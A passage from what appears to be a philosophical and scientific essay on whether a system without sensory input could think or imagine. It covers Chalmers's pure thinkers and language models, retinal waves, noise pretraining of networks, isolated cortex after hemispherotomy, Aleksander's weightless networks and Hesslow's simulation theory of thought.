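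So Chalmers's case for the possibility of a pure thinker works only for someone who accepts his principle and rejects the stricter theories of content. It also gives us no way to recognise a pure thinker. If two sealed machines produced equally orderly activity, we could not use the argument to determine whether either was proving theorems.

### What a pure thinker could think about

Chalmers sees no obstacle to a pure thinker having the thought "I think, therefore I am". This thought involves the concepts of the self, thinking, existence and logical consequence, and the senses do not seem essential to any of them. He says the same about concepts such as object, part, cause, law, chance, truth and reference. With these, a pure thinker could even have thoughts about the outside world, for example that something other than itself causes its thoughts. If it can introspect, it could observe the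 order of its own thoughts and develop a small empirical science to explain them. Without introspection, it could still speculate about the world but would have very little evidence.

A system that never had sensory input would not fully grasp sensory concepts such as red, painful or loud. At best it would understand them the way Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment, understands colour: she knows all the physical facts about it but has lived her whole life in a black and white room. The system would not fully grasp walking or dancing either. It could understand space as a mathematical structure but not as we perceive it, and it might get a concept of time from the succession of its own thoughts. It could not single out a perceived object as "that one". It also could not think about Barack Obama or water as we do, because it has no causal connection to either. It could think of them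 only through descriptions, such as "the person with such-and-such characteristics".

Chalmers concludes that pure thinkers would be "largely structuralist thinkers" about anything that is not mental. Such a thinker would typically hypothesize that there are quantities q, r and s that stand in certain lawful relations. The word "lawful" is meant to keep Newman's objection from making this hypothesis almost empty, but it only helps if the pure thinker has the concept of a law. Chalmers thinks it could, mainly because nobody has shown why having that concept would require senses.

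As Chalmers imagines them, pure thinkers are conscious and have experiences of reasoning. His argument doesn't depend on this, because it also works if a being with no conscious experience can think. He quotes Catherine Wilson's description of Descartes's immortal souls, which would feel neither pain nor pleasure and would be "numb and inert", capable at most of imageless thought and intellectual memory. Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would probably not be much fun, though he thinks there would be more to it than Wilson suggests. He counts desiring as a kind of thinking, so a pure thinker could presumably want to finish a proof. But it is unclear why a being without hunger, pain or pleasure would want to prove one theorem instead of another, or to prove anything.

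### The argument from sensory grounding

Chalmers developed the case of pure thinkers in order to answer an argument about language models:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Therefore, language models lack genuine thought.

He finds versions of it in the work of several critics. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot connect its utterances to the world. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy hold that word meaning must be grounded in perception and action, in machines as well as in people.

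The first premise depends on what a sense is. On Chalmers's broad definition, any input channel counts as a sense, so a language model has one because it receives text from outside. If a sense requires rich sensory experience or analogue representation, a language model arguably has none. Chalmers is tentatively inclined to go further than his broad definition and say that a model is doing a sort of sensing if it processes a textual translation of an image file well enough.

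Chalmers thinks the second premise is more clearly false, because pure thinkers are counterexamples to it. But a language model, unlike a pure thinker, can take in and produce language, so he also describes a "pure thinker/talker" that has this ability and no other senses. Somebody who reads enough sentences about Obama can think about him without ever having met him, since the name connects the reader to him through other speakers. Chalmers argues that a thinker/talker could do the same. He imagines two physically identical ones, one on Earth and the other on a planet where the liquid in the rivers is XYZ rather than H2O. The first would use "water" to refer to H2O and the second would use it to refer to XYZ, though neither would fully understand "red".

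This reply works against the argument as Chalmers states it, because one possible exception refutes a premise about all genuine thought. But his opponents can adopt the narrower premise that systems of the kind we actually build do not learn to think from text alone, even if some other system could think without any input. Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test already looks like such a claim. It concerns what training on text produces, so the possibility of pure thinkers does not affect it. Chalmers doesn't claim to have shown that language models think. He sets aside other objections that need separate answers, including arguments that thought requires biology and that language models have no communicative intentions.

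### Waves in the retina before birth and after

No known animal thinks without ever having sensed anything, but part of an animal can be active before its normal input arrives. Mice open their eyes about 14 days after birth. Until then, cells in the retina fire spontaneously, and each burst spreads to neighbouring cells as a wave. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* distinguishes three stages. Diffuse waves begin around day 16 of embryonic development. After birth, slower and more coherent waves cross large parts of the retina about once a minute. From about the tenth day after birth, faster waves driven by a different neurotransmitter replace them.

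*The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* reviews recordings showing that the waves reach the brain. They start at matching places and travel in matching directions in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals from the eyes, and in the primary visual cortex. Removing an eye makes spontaneous activity in the visual cortex less frequent but does not stop it. Events that involve more than 80 per cent of the cells continue as before, so the cortex probably produces some of its activity itself.

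Waves can organise connections because cells that are close together in the retina tend to fire together. A cell in the brain can use this correlation to pick out inputs from the same small part of the retina, even though no image has ever fallen on it. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* describes mice in which researchers had deleted a receptor from the retina, leaving only small waves with strong local correlations and weak long-distance ones. The map of the retina was normal in the part of the superior colliculus that receives input from one eye, but where both eyes send connections, their inputs failed to separate properly. It seems that the brain needs activity across a whole eye to tell that eye's inputs from the other's. Feller (2009), in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, argues from similar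 experiments that the waves instruct this separation.

In 2021, Ge, Crair and colleagues reported in *Science* that the waves also prepare mice to see movement. Williams explains in *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision* that the waves cross the retina in random directions at first, then begin to flow consistently in one direction in the days before the eyes open. AAAS's *Spontaneous retinal waves simulate optical flow before neonatal mice can see* compares this pattern to optic flow, the way the scene streams past a moving animal. According to Big Think, when the researchers blocked starburst amacrine cells, a type of retinal cell, the waves stopped flowing as they normally do, and the mice did not develop the usual ability to react to visual motion.

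The directional bias of the later waves, however, cannot be enough to make retinal cells selective for direction. Some mice lack the waves of the first week because a genetic change has removed a receptor throughout the body. Their later waves have the normal directional bias, but *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports that their retinas almost entirely lose their selectivity for horizontal motion, whereas raising mice without visual experience has little effect on it. The paper calls the mechanism a mystery. Waves also do not produce everything that is in place when the eyes open. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* found that the retina's selectivity for the orientation of edges develops without either waves or visual experience. The same genetic change does disturb orientation selectivity in the superior colliculus.

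The developing mouse also receives some sensory input before its eyes open. Light passing through the closed eyelids can influence the last stage of retinal waves, and a newborn pup can feel and smell. Still, the map of the retina and the separation of the two eyes' inputs depend heavily on activity that no external object caused.

### Noise that evolution or training has shaped

On an informational account, a retinal wave carries no information about what is in front of a mouse pup. A wave that resembles forward motion occurs while the pup is lying still, but it doesn't follow that the pup falsely represents itself as running. AAAS compares the waves to dreaming of a walk through a world not yet experienced, but a wave may only strengthen some connections and weaken others, without any mechanism in the brain using it as a sign of movement.

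The case for inherited content is stronger for the circuits that the waves help to build. If natural selection preserved directional waves because mice with them could respond to moving things as soon as their eyes opened, those circuits have the function of detecting motion before they have detected any. A teleological theorist could say that a motion detector already has content on the first day of vision, and that the animal's ancestors had the relevant contact with the world. The evidence for this evolutionary history is indirect. Researchers have seen retinal waves in turtles, chicks, rats, cats and monkeys, which suggests that the waves are old and useful, but amphibians apparently lack them. The direction of the late waves could also be partly a by-product of how the retina is wired.

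Engineers can give artificial networks shaped noise too. In *ReWaRD*, researchers trained convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, on simulated images of retinal waves. The networks developed features that closely match those of the human primary visual cortex, and their later performance improved about as much as with a state-of-the-art pretraining method. The networks saw no photographs during this stage, but they did have input, and its form was based on what biologists had learned about real retinas.

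*Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) describes a system in which the shape of the noise is itself learnable. Before the network receives anything from its environment, a random process supplies values to its input units:

o(t+1) = o(t) + α(μ − o(t)) + W(t), with W(t) drawn from N(0, Σ).

At each step, the input o moves towards an average μ at a rate α, and a random disturbance W is added. The matrix Σ determines which inputs tend to rise and fall together. Since α, μ and Σ are all learnable, training could select noise in which two inputs are correlated because they are correlated in the environment. A fact about the environment would then influence how a new network develops, even though that network had never encountered the environment. If an engineer set Σ at random instead, the network would not inherit any such fact.

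### Pretraining on pure noise

Se-Bum Paik's group at KAIST, a Korean research university, has studied noise with no such shape. In *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport*, Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024) used a small network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs, one for each class. At every pretraining step, they drew random inputs from a Gaussian distribution and paired them with random labels. The two were unrelated, so the network could not learn to predict the labels better than chance.

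The training loss fell anyway. An untrained network's outputs favour some classes strongly for no good reason, and random labels punish this. If all ten labels are equally common and independent of the input, the expected loss for output probabilities p₁ to p₁₀ is

−(1/10)(ln p₁ + … + ln p₁₀).

This is smallest when every probability is 1/10, where it equals ln 10, or about 2.30. The network therefore does best by giving every class the same probability for every input, and its outputs moved close to that.

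Something else changed in the weights. The usual training method, backpropagation, sends each layer an error signal computed from the next layer's forward weights W. A real neuron probably has no way of knowing these weights, so the researchers used a more biologically plausible method called feedback alignment, which sends the errors back through fixed random weights B. The two error signals are

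backpropagation: δ(l) = (W(l)ᵀ δ(l+1)) ⊙ φ′(o(l))

feedback alignment: δ(l) = (B(l) δ(l+1)) ⊙ φ′(o(l)),

where φ′ is the slope of the unit's response and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. Feedback alignment works well only if the forward weights come to resemble the feedback weights. At first the angle between them is about 90 degrees, so they are unrelated. Training on noise reduced it significantly, and the network could then make better use of its errors when real data arrived. The average accuracy over three runs, in per cent, was:

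| Image dataset | Feedback alignment only | Noise first, then feedback alignment | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.26 | 97.76 | 97.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.47 | 88.26 | 88.87 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and objects) | 50.54 | 53.58 | 54.01 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20.17 | 24.45 | 24.55 |
| STL-10 (objects) | 36.21 | 41.01 | 42.72 |

Pretraining on noise removed most of the disadvantage of feedback alignment, and on harder datasets the gain was several percentage points. When the network learned from data first, though, later training on noise hardly changed its weights. Networks pretrained on noise were also better at recognising shifted, rotated or resized digits. These were feedforward networks, and Cheon and colleagues say that other architectures, such as convolutional ones, need further investigation.

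Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, compared a network's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, with its accuracy. A well-calibrated network that is 70 per cent confident is right 70 per cent of the time. To measure the error, they grouped answers by confidence, calculated the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight. Six-layer networks trained on 4,000 images from CIFAR-10 were overconfident. In networks of the same kind that were first trained on noise, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was not significantly different from zero. In 2026, Cheon and Paik published work on the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, titled *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*.

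During noise pretraining, before the network had trained on any real images, its confidence about photographs and house numbers fell towards chance, while its accuracy stayed at chance. The network was giving nearly equal probabilities to ten outputs that did not stand for anything, since nothing yet connected them with cats or horses. It would therefore be too generous to say that the network had learned that it did not know what the pictures showed.

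A sealed computer with a random number generator could run this whole procedure. Its network would become easier to train but would learn nothing about the world, because the random numbers carry no information about anything outside the computer. Only the network's design contains information about the world. Paik's group chose 784 inputs because an MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, and ten outputs because there are ten digits.

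### Islands of awareness

None of these networks gives us a reason to think that a system without input has experiences. The human brain might give us one, since it certainly has experiences when it receives input. In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini discussed the possibility of "islands of awareness", pieces of brain that generate their own experiences, such as dreams, while exchanging nothing with the outside world.

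Hemispherotomy may create such a piece of brain. In this operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the connections between a diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, and the rest of the brain, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The patient can still talk and move using the other hemisphere. The isolated cortex has no way to report anything or to receive sensory signals, except in some cases through a remaining connection from the olfactory bulb.

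Earlier brain-imaging studies found that isolated hemispheres keep many of their normal patterns of coordinated activity, and one group took this as a sign of a possible island of awareness. However, these patterns can also survive in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro, Bayne, Seth, Massimini and colleagues, 2025) therefore used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. The team studied ten awake children, seven with a whole hemisphere disconnected and three with a large part of one. They compared recordings from the year before surgery with recordings made about 20 months after it on average (range roughly 7 to 35 months).

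They measured the power of slow activity between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second, and the spectral exponent, which is the slope of the roughly straight line formed by plotting power against frequency on logarithmic axes. A more negative exponent means that slow activity is more dominant. After surgery, the exponent was more negative in the isolated cortex than in the opposite cortex in all ten children. When compared with recordings of 44 other children awake and asleep, the isolated cortex's values fell between those of the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, while the opposite cortex's values resembled those of wakefulness.

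Slow waves are evidence against rich experience because they reflect brief periods in which many cortical neurons fall silent together. These silences interrupt the complex back-and-forth activity that is necessary for consciousness according to several theories. Sleepers are also more likely to report no dream when their EEG shows strong slow activity and little fast activity. Colombo and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with absent or reduced awareness.

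The paper does not claim that slow waves prove the isolated cortex is unconscious. In three studies that woke people repeatedly from non-REM sleep, people reported no experience at all after 22 to 50 per cent of awakenings, and dreams or vague dreaming without content after the rest. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious while their EEG shows prominent slow waves. The isolated cortex also had smaller and longer slow waves than those of normal sleep, and it had no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. Scalp electrodes could miss a small region that was behaving differently. The tissue was diseased before the operation and already showed slightly slower activity than the other side.

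Another reason not to apply the result to a mind that has never had senses is that each isolated cortex had belonged to a child who could see, hear and move. If it did dream, the dreams might have drawn on the years before the operation. Lab-grown brain organoids, small pieces of tissue that develop outside a body, come closer to a lifelong absence of input. Colombo and colleagues note that some arguments against consciousness in organoids would not apply to the isolated hemisphere, because it once had sensory input.

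Besides removing sensory input, the operation cuts the cortex off from the thalamus and from the brainstem systems that keep it awake. Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of these connections. By contrast, the spectral exponent can indicate consciousness in people who are dreaming under ketamine and are largely cut off from their surroundings. A cortex that had no sensory input but still received the brainstem's waking signals might show quite different activity, and would be a much closer match for the floating man.

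## Keeping a perception-like state after the stimulus is gone

If an isolated piece of cortex dreams of things the child once saw, it must have kept some trace of seeing them after losing its connection to the eyes. Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, built neural networks that keep such traces. Once trained, these networks can hold a picture of their last input after the input stops, using the same neurons that held the picture while the input was present. The method would suit the office robot because its sensors worked for weeks before anyone capped them.

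### Five axioms

Aleksander's starting point is introspection. He asks what being conscious is like for him, writes the answer down as a few basic claims, and looks for mechanisms that could support each claim. He and Barry Dunmall published five of them in 2003 and called them axioms, because they rest on intuition and not on proof. Aleksander (2004), in *Models Consciousness*, words them roughly as follows:

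1. Perception: I am in the middle of an "out there" world.
2. Imagination: I can recall such worlds, and imagine worlds I have never experienced.
3. Attention: I am conscious only of what I attend to.
4. Planning: I imagine future events and choose actions that get me what I want.
5. Emotion: My emotions affect my decisions, and my decisions affect my emotions.

Aleksander thinks that all five axioms are necessary for being conscious, but that a sufficient set might be very large and would depend on the investigator. The planning and emotion axioms concern what an agent does next. The first two of the five matter most here. Their mechanisms are relevant to what an offline state could be about, even if they don't explain consciousness.

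### What something is and where it is

A depiction, in Aleksander's sense, is an internal state that reproduces the form of a perceived scene and places it relative to the perceiver's own movements. In *Reverse Engineering the Mind*, Aleksander contrasts this with IDA, a program that finds new postings for US Navy sailors. IDA might represent Florida by the symbol "FL". It can suggest Florida as a posting, but it has no state that describes what being there is like unless a programmer adds one.

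A perception-like state must record where things are as well as what they look like. The eye sees sharply only in a small central region, the fovea, so when someone looks at the nose on a face and then at the ear, both fall on the same part of the retina. The visual signal shows what each thing is but not where it is. Aleksander and Morton (2009), in *Phenomenal Weightless Machines*, get the location from muscle signals. While the gaze is on the nose, at coordinates (0,0), the eye-muscle signal selects a neural area with that index, which learns the nose. A small shift of gaze to the ear selects an area centred on (1,0), which learns the ear. The combined state covers more than the eye can take in at one moment, and the face in it stays still when the eye moves. Larger movements, such as turning the head, take the network from one whole state to another.

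Aleksander calls this use of muscle signals "locking". As evidence that brains do it, he lists more than a dozen studies, including a 1989 paper by Galletti and Battaglini on gaze-locked activity in V3, a visual area of the cortex. The studies support the claim that brains combine visual and muscular signals, but recordings from cells can't settle whether the combination produces the feeling of being in the middle of a world.

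Locking is useful to an agent that has lost its senses because the muscle signals come from inside the agent. Aleksander suggests that inner attention works by generating these signals. To recall the ear, the network would produce the signal for (1,0) without moving the eye. Similarly, the capped robot could produce the signal for a quarter turn to the left, keep its wheels still, and reactivate whatever it learned in that direction.

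### How a pattern keeps itself going

Imagination needs a state that lasts without its cause. Aleksander treats the network as a state machine, in which the next state depends on the current state and the input:

s(t+1) = d(s(t), i(t)).

Here s is the pattern of activity across the network, i is the input, and d is the rule that training builds up. Aleksander's neurons are "weightless", meaning they have no adjustable connection strengths. Each neuron has a lookup table that pairs patterns of 0s and 1s on its incoming lines with an output of 0 or 1. When a new pattern arrives, the neuron gives the output of the stored pattern that differs from it in the fewest places. In the version that Aleksander and Morton (2014) describe in *Learning State Prediction Using a Weightless Neural Explorer*, the neuron chooses its output at random if equally close stored patterns have conflicting outputs or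 if no stored pattern is close enough.

In iconic training, each neuron learns to output one pixel of the input image, so the network's state becomes a copy of the image. The trainer then presents noise at the input and teaches the network to stay in that state, until noise no longer disturbs it. Aleksander and Morton (2019), in *Systems with 'subjective feelings'*, write φ for a neutral input of this kind. If the input iₐ has put the network in state sₐ and φ follows, the network stays in sₐ, which they describe as a state about the last input seen. Often the network also moves towards sₐ from similar states, and sₐ is then called an attractor.

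A network of six neurons can illustrate this. It no longer receives external input, and each neuron takes in three of the six pixels in the current state. Training has stored two patterns, A = 111000 and B = 000111. The network starts at 110010, which is A with the third and fifth pixels wrong.

The third neuron takes input from pixels 1, 2 and 5. It has learned to output 1 for 110, its input when the pixels show A, and 0 for 001, its input when they show B. Its input is now 111, which differs from 110 in one place and from 001 in two, so it outputs 1 and repairs its pixel. The first neuron takes input from pixels 2, 3 and 5, two of which are damaged. Its input is 101, which is closer to its B pattern (001) than to its A pattern (110), so it outputs 0 and introduces a new error. If no other neuron takes input from both damaged pixels, the others all output the correct values for A, and the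 next state is 011000. Only one pixel is now wrong. A single wrong pixel can't change any neuron's output, so the state after that is 111000, and it stays there.

If four pixels had been wrong at the start, the state would have been closer to B, and the network would probably have ended there with no internal sign of a mistake. A final state of A carries information about the last input if it has persisted since the image of A was present, but if it emerged from a random start, it shows only that A was among the training images.

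### What the networks did

Aleksander's group and Brunel University built MAGNUS, software for running many neural automata together, in the early 1990s. Aleksander describes iconic learning in MAGNUS as patterns of activity that continue after the perceptual input is gone. *Multidisciplinary Intersections on Artificial-Human Vividness*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which MAGNUS received parts of a portrait one after another. The review reports that MAGNUS formed a state for each part, associated the states with words such as "eye", "nose" and "pipe", and linked the states to each other, for example the pipe with the mouth.

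The second axiom also covers things the agent has never experienced. In Times Higher Education, Aleksander explains how MAGNUS handled descriptions of unseen objects. Some parts of the network responded to features such as colour or shape, and words alone could activate them. A separate "awareness area" then combined the features into an image. A network that had seen green cubes and red balls might form an image of a green ball. Such a state is new, but past input gave each of its parts a meaning, and the words determine how the parts combine.

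Aleksander and Gamez (2009) tested recall more exactly in *Iconic Training and Effective Information*. They trained a sheet of 98 by 98 weightless neurons on pictures of the faces of Einstein, Mandela, Obama and Sarkozy. The sheet had no external input. When each neuron had 32 connections to others chosen at random, the network consistently settled into one of the four faces. In the run they show, it went from random noise to a face in four steps.

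With only six connections per neuron, the network kept the pictures of Obama and Sarkozy but merged those of Mandela and Einstein into one. The Mandela and Einstein photographs share large white areas, so a neuron with few connections can receive exactly the same inputs from both while having to output 1 for one face and 0 for the other. A neuron trained on these contradictory examples gives the network no useful information.

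Aleksander and Gamez measured the loss using effective information, which is how much arriving in a state narrows down where the network started. The sheet has 2^9604 possible states. If a quarter of them lead to each face, arriving at a face narrows the possible starting states from 2^9604 to 2^9602, which is 2 bits. They assigned half the starting states to the fused face, so arriving at it gives only 1 bit.

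When each neuron was instead connected to the 25 neurons in a 5 by 5 square, the network could still restore a face after the researchers had set 70 per cent of its pixels arbitrarily. But when it started from pure noise, it settled into stable patchworks of several faces, which Aleksander and Gamez call nightmarish. In 30 trials they never got the same patchwork twice. Neighbouring neurons settled on one face while neurons further away settled on another, and the regions grew until they met. Larger squares gave less fragmented results. The patchworks generated more than 2 bits of effective information, although the researchers couldn't calculate the exact amount. By that measure they were more informative than the faces produced under random connection, even though the network had never been given any of the patchworks.

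Aleksander says that recall also gets worse as a network learns more states, and he thinks this may be why we experience a memory as a less accurate version of the original.

Iconic training can also store sequences. Aleksander and Morton trained a sheet of 144 by 144 neurons on pictures of Betty, a crow at Oxford University, making a tool to get a food container out of a jar. When given an initial picture, the network then produced the rest of the sequence internally. They call the result only "quasi-phenomenal" because the pictures show the scene as an onlooker would see it. A first-person version would need the muscle signals.

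### Dreams and hallucinations

People have vivid visual dreams with their eyes closed, and these dreams often rearrange familiar people and places. People blind from birth generally report dreams of sounds, touch and movement without pictures. Both facts fit the idea that offline states take their form from earlier input. Aleksander and Morton's model also allows dreams to wander. Under the neutral input φ, a state that has had several successors in the past can stay as it is or change to any of them, with probabilities that depend partly on the network's past experience.

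Hallucinations after sight loss fit the model less well. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people whose sight has failed through damage to the eye or the visual pathways see patterns, faces or whole figures, sometimes in elaborate costume. They often don't recognise the faces. A network that can only return to stored pictures would not produce an unfamiliar face. The patchwork networks fit better because they join learned fragments into something new, but a convincing face also needs parts that belong together.

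In 1998 Dominic ffytche and colleagues scanned the brains of people with Charles Bonnet syndrome while they were hallucinating. Hallucinations of colour coincided with activity in a region that specialises in colour, and hallucinations of faces with activity in a region that responds to faces. On the informational account, it matters whether perception and imagination share structures. Iconic training guarantees that they do in machines, and the scans suggest at least some overlap in people.

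Sighted people can also hallucinate when visual input is poor. In experiments at McGill University in the 1950s, healthy volunteers lay in a small room for days wearing translucent goggles that let in light but no shapes. Many began to see patterns, and some saw whole scenes. The goggles reduced visual input but did not remove it, so the volunteers' condition resembles that of an iconically trained network receiving noise.

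### Telling imagining from seeing

If recalled and perceived faces have the same format and occupy the same neurons, something else has to distinguish them. Psychologists call telling them apart reality monitoring, and Aleksander gave one of his visual models a simple form of it. The model imagines a face at random when its simulated eyes are closed, with most of the activity in its imagination module, whereas most of the activity is in the perceptual module when its eyes are open. The system checks which module is more active and reports whether it is seeing or imagining.

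Human brains seem to distinguish perception from imagination partly by the strength of the signal. In a study published in *Neuron* in 2025, Nadine Dijkstra, Stephen Fleming and colleagues asked people to look for a faint pattern in visual noise while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. People who vividly imagined the same pattern were more likely to say it was really there, even when the screen showed only noise. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain, was stronger when people judged a pattern to be real, whether or not it was. Imagined patterns usually produce weaker activity there, so strength is normally a good guide. Strength would mislead an agent whose offline states were as strong as its perceptions, and iconic training tends to make them that strong.

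In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) suggest that sentience may have evolved to keep track of the difference between how things appear and how they are. They define functional sentience as the meaningful processing of sensory signals that are both assertoric and qualitative. A signal is assertoric if the system takes it at first sight to reflect the present state of the world and can't easily ignore it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has measured them. To model this, Demin and colleagues give the sensory signal much more weight than any conflicting input.

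A qualitative signal must be immediately available for the agent to think about and act on, must reflect the agent's own state, and must have a place in a structure of similarities. Red, for instance, looks more like pink than like blue. A language model can state this fact, but Demin and colleagues regard that as knowledge of how others perceive colours.

Demin and colleagues use pain to argue that both properties are needed. An agent might detect a signal labelled "sharp pain" without being able to tell whether it was more like a dull pain or the touch of a feather. Another might look for damage, find none, and lose the pain at once, and neither agent would have pain as we know it. They assume that a computational account of sentience is possible, and they don't claim that a machine with both kinds of signal would be conscious in the way we are.

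On this definition, ordinary imagining doesn't qualify because it isn't assertoric. We can picture a desk without any inclination to walk around it. But many people with Charles Bonnet syndrome keep seeing a hallucinated figure that they know isn't real, just as the lines keep looking unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Lucid dreams also continue while the dreamer knows they are dreams. So a signal could be assertoric without an external cause, provided that the internal activity enters the system where sensory signals normally do.

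To keep such signals from misleading a machine, Demin and colleagues propose epistemic tags. A second network examines the first network's representation and estimates the probability that it is accurate. If no independent check is available, the second network can predict the next representation from past ones and lower its estimate when the prediction is poor. They reason that signals from outside are often more predictable than hallucinations from random noise.

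That reasoning fails for an attractor. A recalled face that leads back to itself is the same at every step, so the prediction error is zero and the tag would mark the face as highly reliable. The capped robot would do better with another of their suggestions, checking whether a percept changes as it should when the agent moves. A frozen image of a desk wouldn't shift when the robot turned. But if the robot has learned to shift its images to match its own movements, the imagined desk would also shift correctly. The robot would then have to compare one sense with another, for example by driving forward until it touched something.

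### Does the state only borrow its meaning?

One objection to Aleksander's account is that the recalled state has no meaning of its own, because everything in it comes from earlier input. John Searle made a related complaint that symbol systems have no real relation to the objects they represent. In *Towards intentional neural systems*, Aleksander, Evans and Sales (1995) responded to Searle by arguing that a network can develop such a relation through iconic training.

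The account applies only when sensory input is temporarily absent, because it depends on past input. Human memories depend on past input too, so this is not a defect in itself. Before training, a weightless neuron's table contains only instructions to choose an output at random, so a network of such neurons that had never received input would produce noise and have no stored states to recall.

It is harder to say what the recalled state is about. By Aleksander and Morton's criterion, a state is about an input if it is equal to that input or uniquely similar to it. The fused picture of Mandela and Einstein would then be about neither man. Resemblance also isn't enough for aboutness, since the photograph of Obama resembles the network's state but is not about it. Adding the training history to the criterion solves that problem, but the training only taught the neurons to reproduce pixels. It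 never required them to recognise Obama in a second photograph or corrected them for mistaking someone else for him. The state therefore seems to be about a particular pattern of black and white at the input, and there seems to be little reason to think it is about a person.

### A picture that only the designer can see

The other objection is that the state's resemblance to a picture plays no part in how the network behaves. Aleksander and Gamez chose recognisable images partly because a researcher can follow the network's state by looking at a screen. If we moved the neurons to random positions on the screen without changing their connections, the network would behave exactly as before, but the researcher would see speckle instead of Einstein.

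Part of the resemblance survives the rearrangement. In the network with 5 by 5 squares, neurons for nearby pixels are connected, so the wiring reflects which parts of a face are near each other. The randomly connected network lacks this structure, though it recalled whole faces more reliably from noise.

Locking gives a better answer because it connects the layout of the state to the system's actions. If the area indexed (1,0) holds the ear, moving the eye by that amount brings the ear into view, and no observer has to interpret a screen. Aleksander and Morton describe an automaton that moves in four directions and associates an action with each of its states. Each action determines the next input, so a series of states comes to correspond to a route through the automaton's surroundings.

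The objection succeeds against the face networks because they had no actions to guide. Aleksander's list of systems from 2002 includes a mobile robot that he says depicts the world from its own point of view, recalls things it isn't attending to, and goes after a colour that interests it. If the robot uses what it recalls to find an object it can no longer see, it exploits the match between its state and the room, as Shea's theory requires, so the match no longer matters only to the designer.

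## Robots that imagine by predicting their own sensations

Iconic training lets a network hold or replay what it once received. The capped robot would gain more from being able to predict what would happen if it turned left. It could do this with a forward model, which makes each prediction, and a loop that feeds the predictions back in as input. Researchers have built several versions of this loop since 1990, and some of these researchers switched off a robot's sensors to see how far it could drive on predictions alone.

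### Thinking as behaviour that stays inside

Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund University, has argued since 1994 that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. Hesslow, in *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception*, bases this theory on three assumptions about the brain:

- Covert behaviour: the brain can prepare an action and stop before any muscle moves.
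- Sensory reactivation: the brain can activate its own sensory areas much as an external stimulus would.
- Anticipation: preparing an action, whether or not the action follows, can bring about the sensory activity that the action would normally cause.

Together they form a loop. Normally a situation S1 causes sensory activity s1, which leads to a prepared response r1 and then to the visible response R1. The response changes the situation to S2, which causes sensory activity s2. If R1 regularly turns S1 into S2, the brain can learn the connection, and r1 then produces s2 directly. This activity leads to a new prepared response r2, which produces s3, and so on, while the body stays still.

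An experiment with rats shows how the loop could be useful. In 1949 Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman let rats explore a T-shaped maze with food in both arms. The left arm ended in a dark box and the right arm in a light one. The experimenters then shocked the rats in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, the rats went right, although a left turn had never led to a shock. Hesslow argues that preparing to turn left reactivates the sight of the dark box, which the rats now fear, and that this fear stops the turn. The prediction would not affect the rat's choice without the fear.

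The evidence for the three assumptions is uneven. In *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, Hesslow (2012) reports that pianists activate the same frontal and parietal areas when they play a piece and when they imagine playing it. One patient with damage to both parietal lobes moved a hand without noticing when asked only to imagine moving it. Sensory reactivation has similar support. Imagining flashes of light increases activity in the visual cortex, and imagining a touch on the arm increases activity in the area that receives signals from the arm.

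Hesslow concedes that there is little direct evidence for anticipation. People are better at predicting how far they can tilt a glass before the water spills if they imagine tilting it, which suggests that the imagined movement helps to produce the imagined result. But the cortex responds less to sounds and touches that we produce ourselves, so one could argue that actions suppress sensory activity instead of causing it. Both effects may be real, since a brain that can predict an input well enough to cancel it might also be able to use the prediction when the input is missing.

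Hesslow avoids the terms "representation" and "internal model" because he thinks they seem to explain more than they do, and that associations are enough. The question of content remains, however. If somebody has painted the dark box white, a rat that still anticipates a dark box is wrong, and we need to explain what makes it wrong whether or not we call its state a representation.

### A map learned from memory

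Chrisley had already designed a loop of this kind, the Connectionist Navigational Map, in 1990. In *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology*, Chrisley and Holland (1994) tested it on a simulated agent in a 9-by-9 grid. The agent can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, and has a four-bit sensation in each cell. There are only 16 possible sensations for 81 cells, so at least one must occur in six or more cells, and the agent can't tell where it is from a sensation alone.

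For this reason the network feeds back a predicted location instead of a predicted sensation. It represents a location by a code of five numbers. One part of the network, T, takes a location code and a move and produces the code for the next location. Another part, D, takes a location code and produces the sensation to expect there. If a is the code for the starting point, the predicted sensation after a move north and then a move east is

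D(T(T(a, north), east)).

The agent makes one journey that starts and ends at a place called home, and stores its moves and the sensations that followed them. It then learns the map without moving. Starting with an arbitrary code for home, it goes through the remembered moves one by one and predicts the sensation after each. It uses the differences between the predicted and remembered sensations to adjust the network's weights. Adjusting the weights also changes the codes, so after every six passes the agent works through the route again to generate new ones. Chrisley and Holland kept the current sensation out of the network's input so that it had to rely on its own codes.

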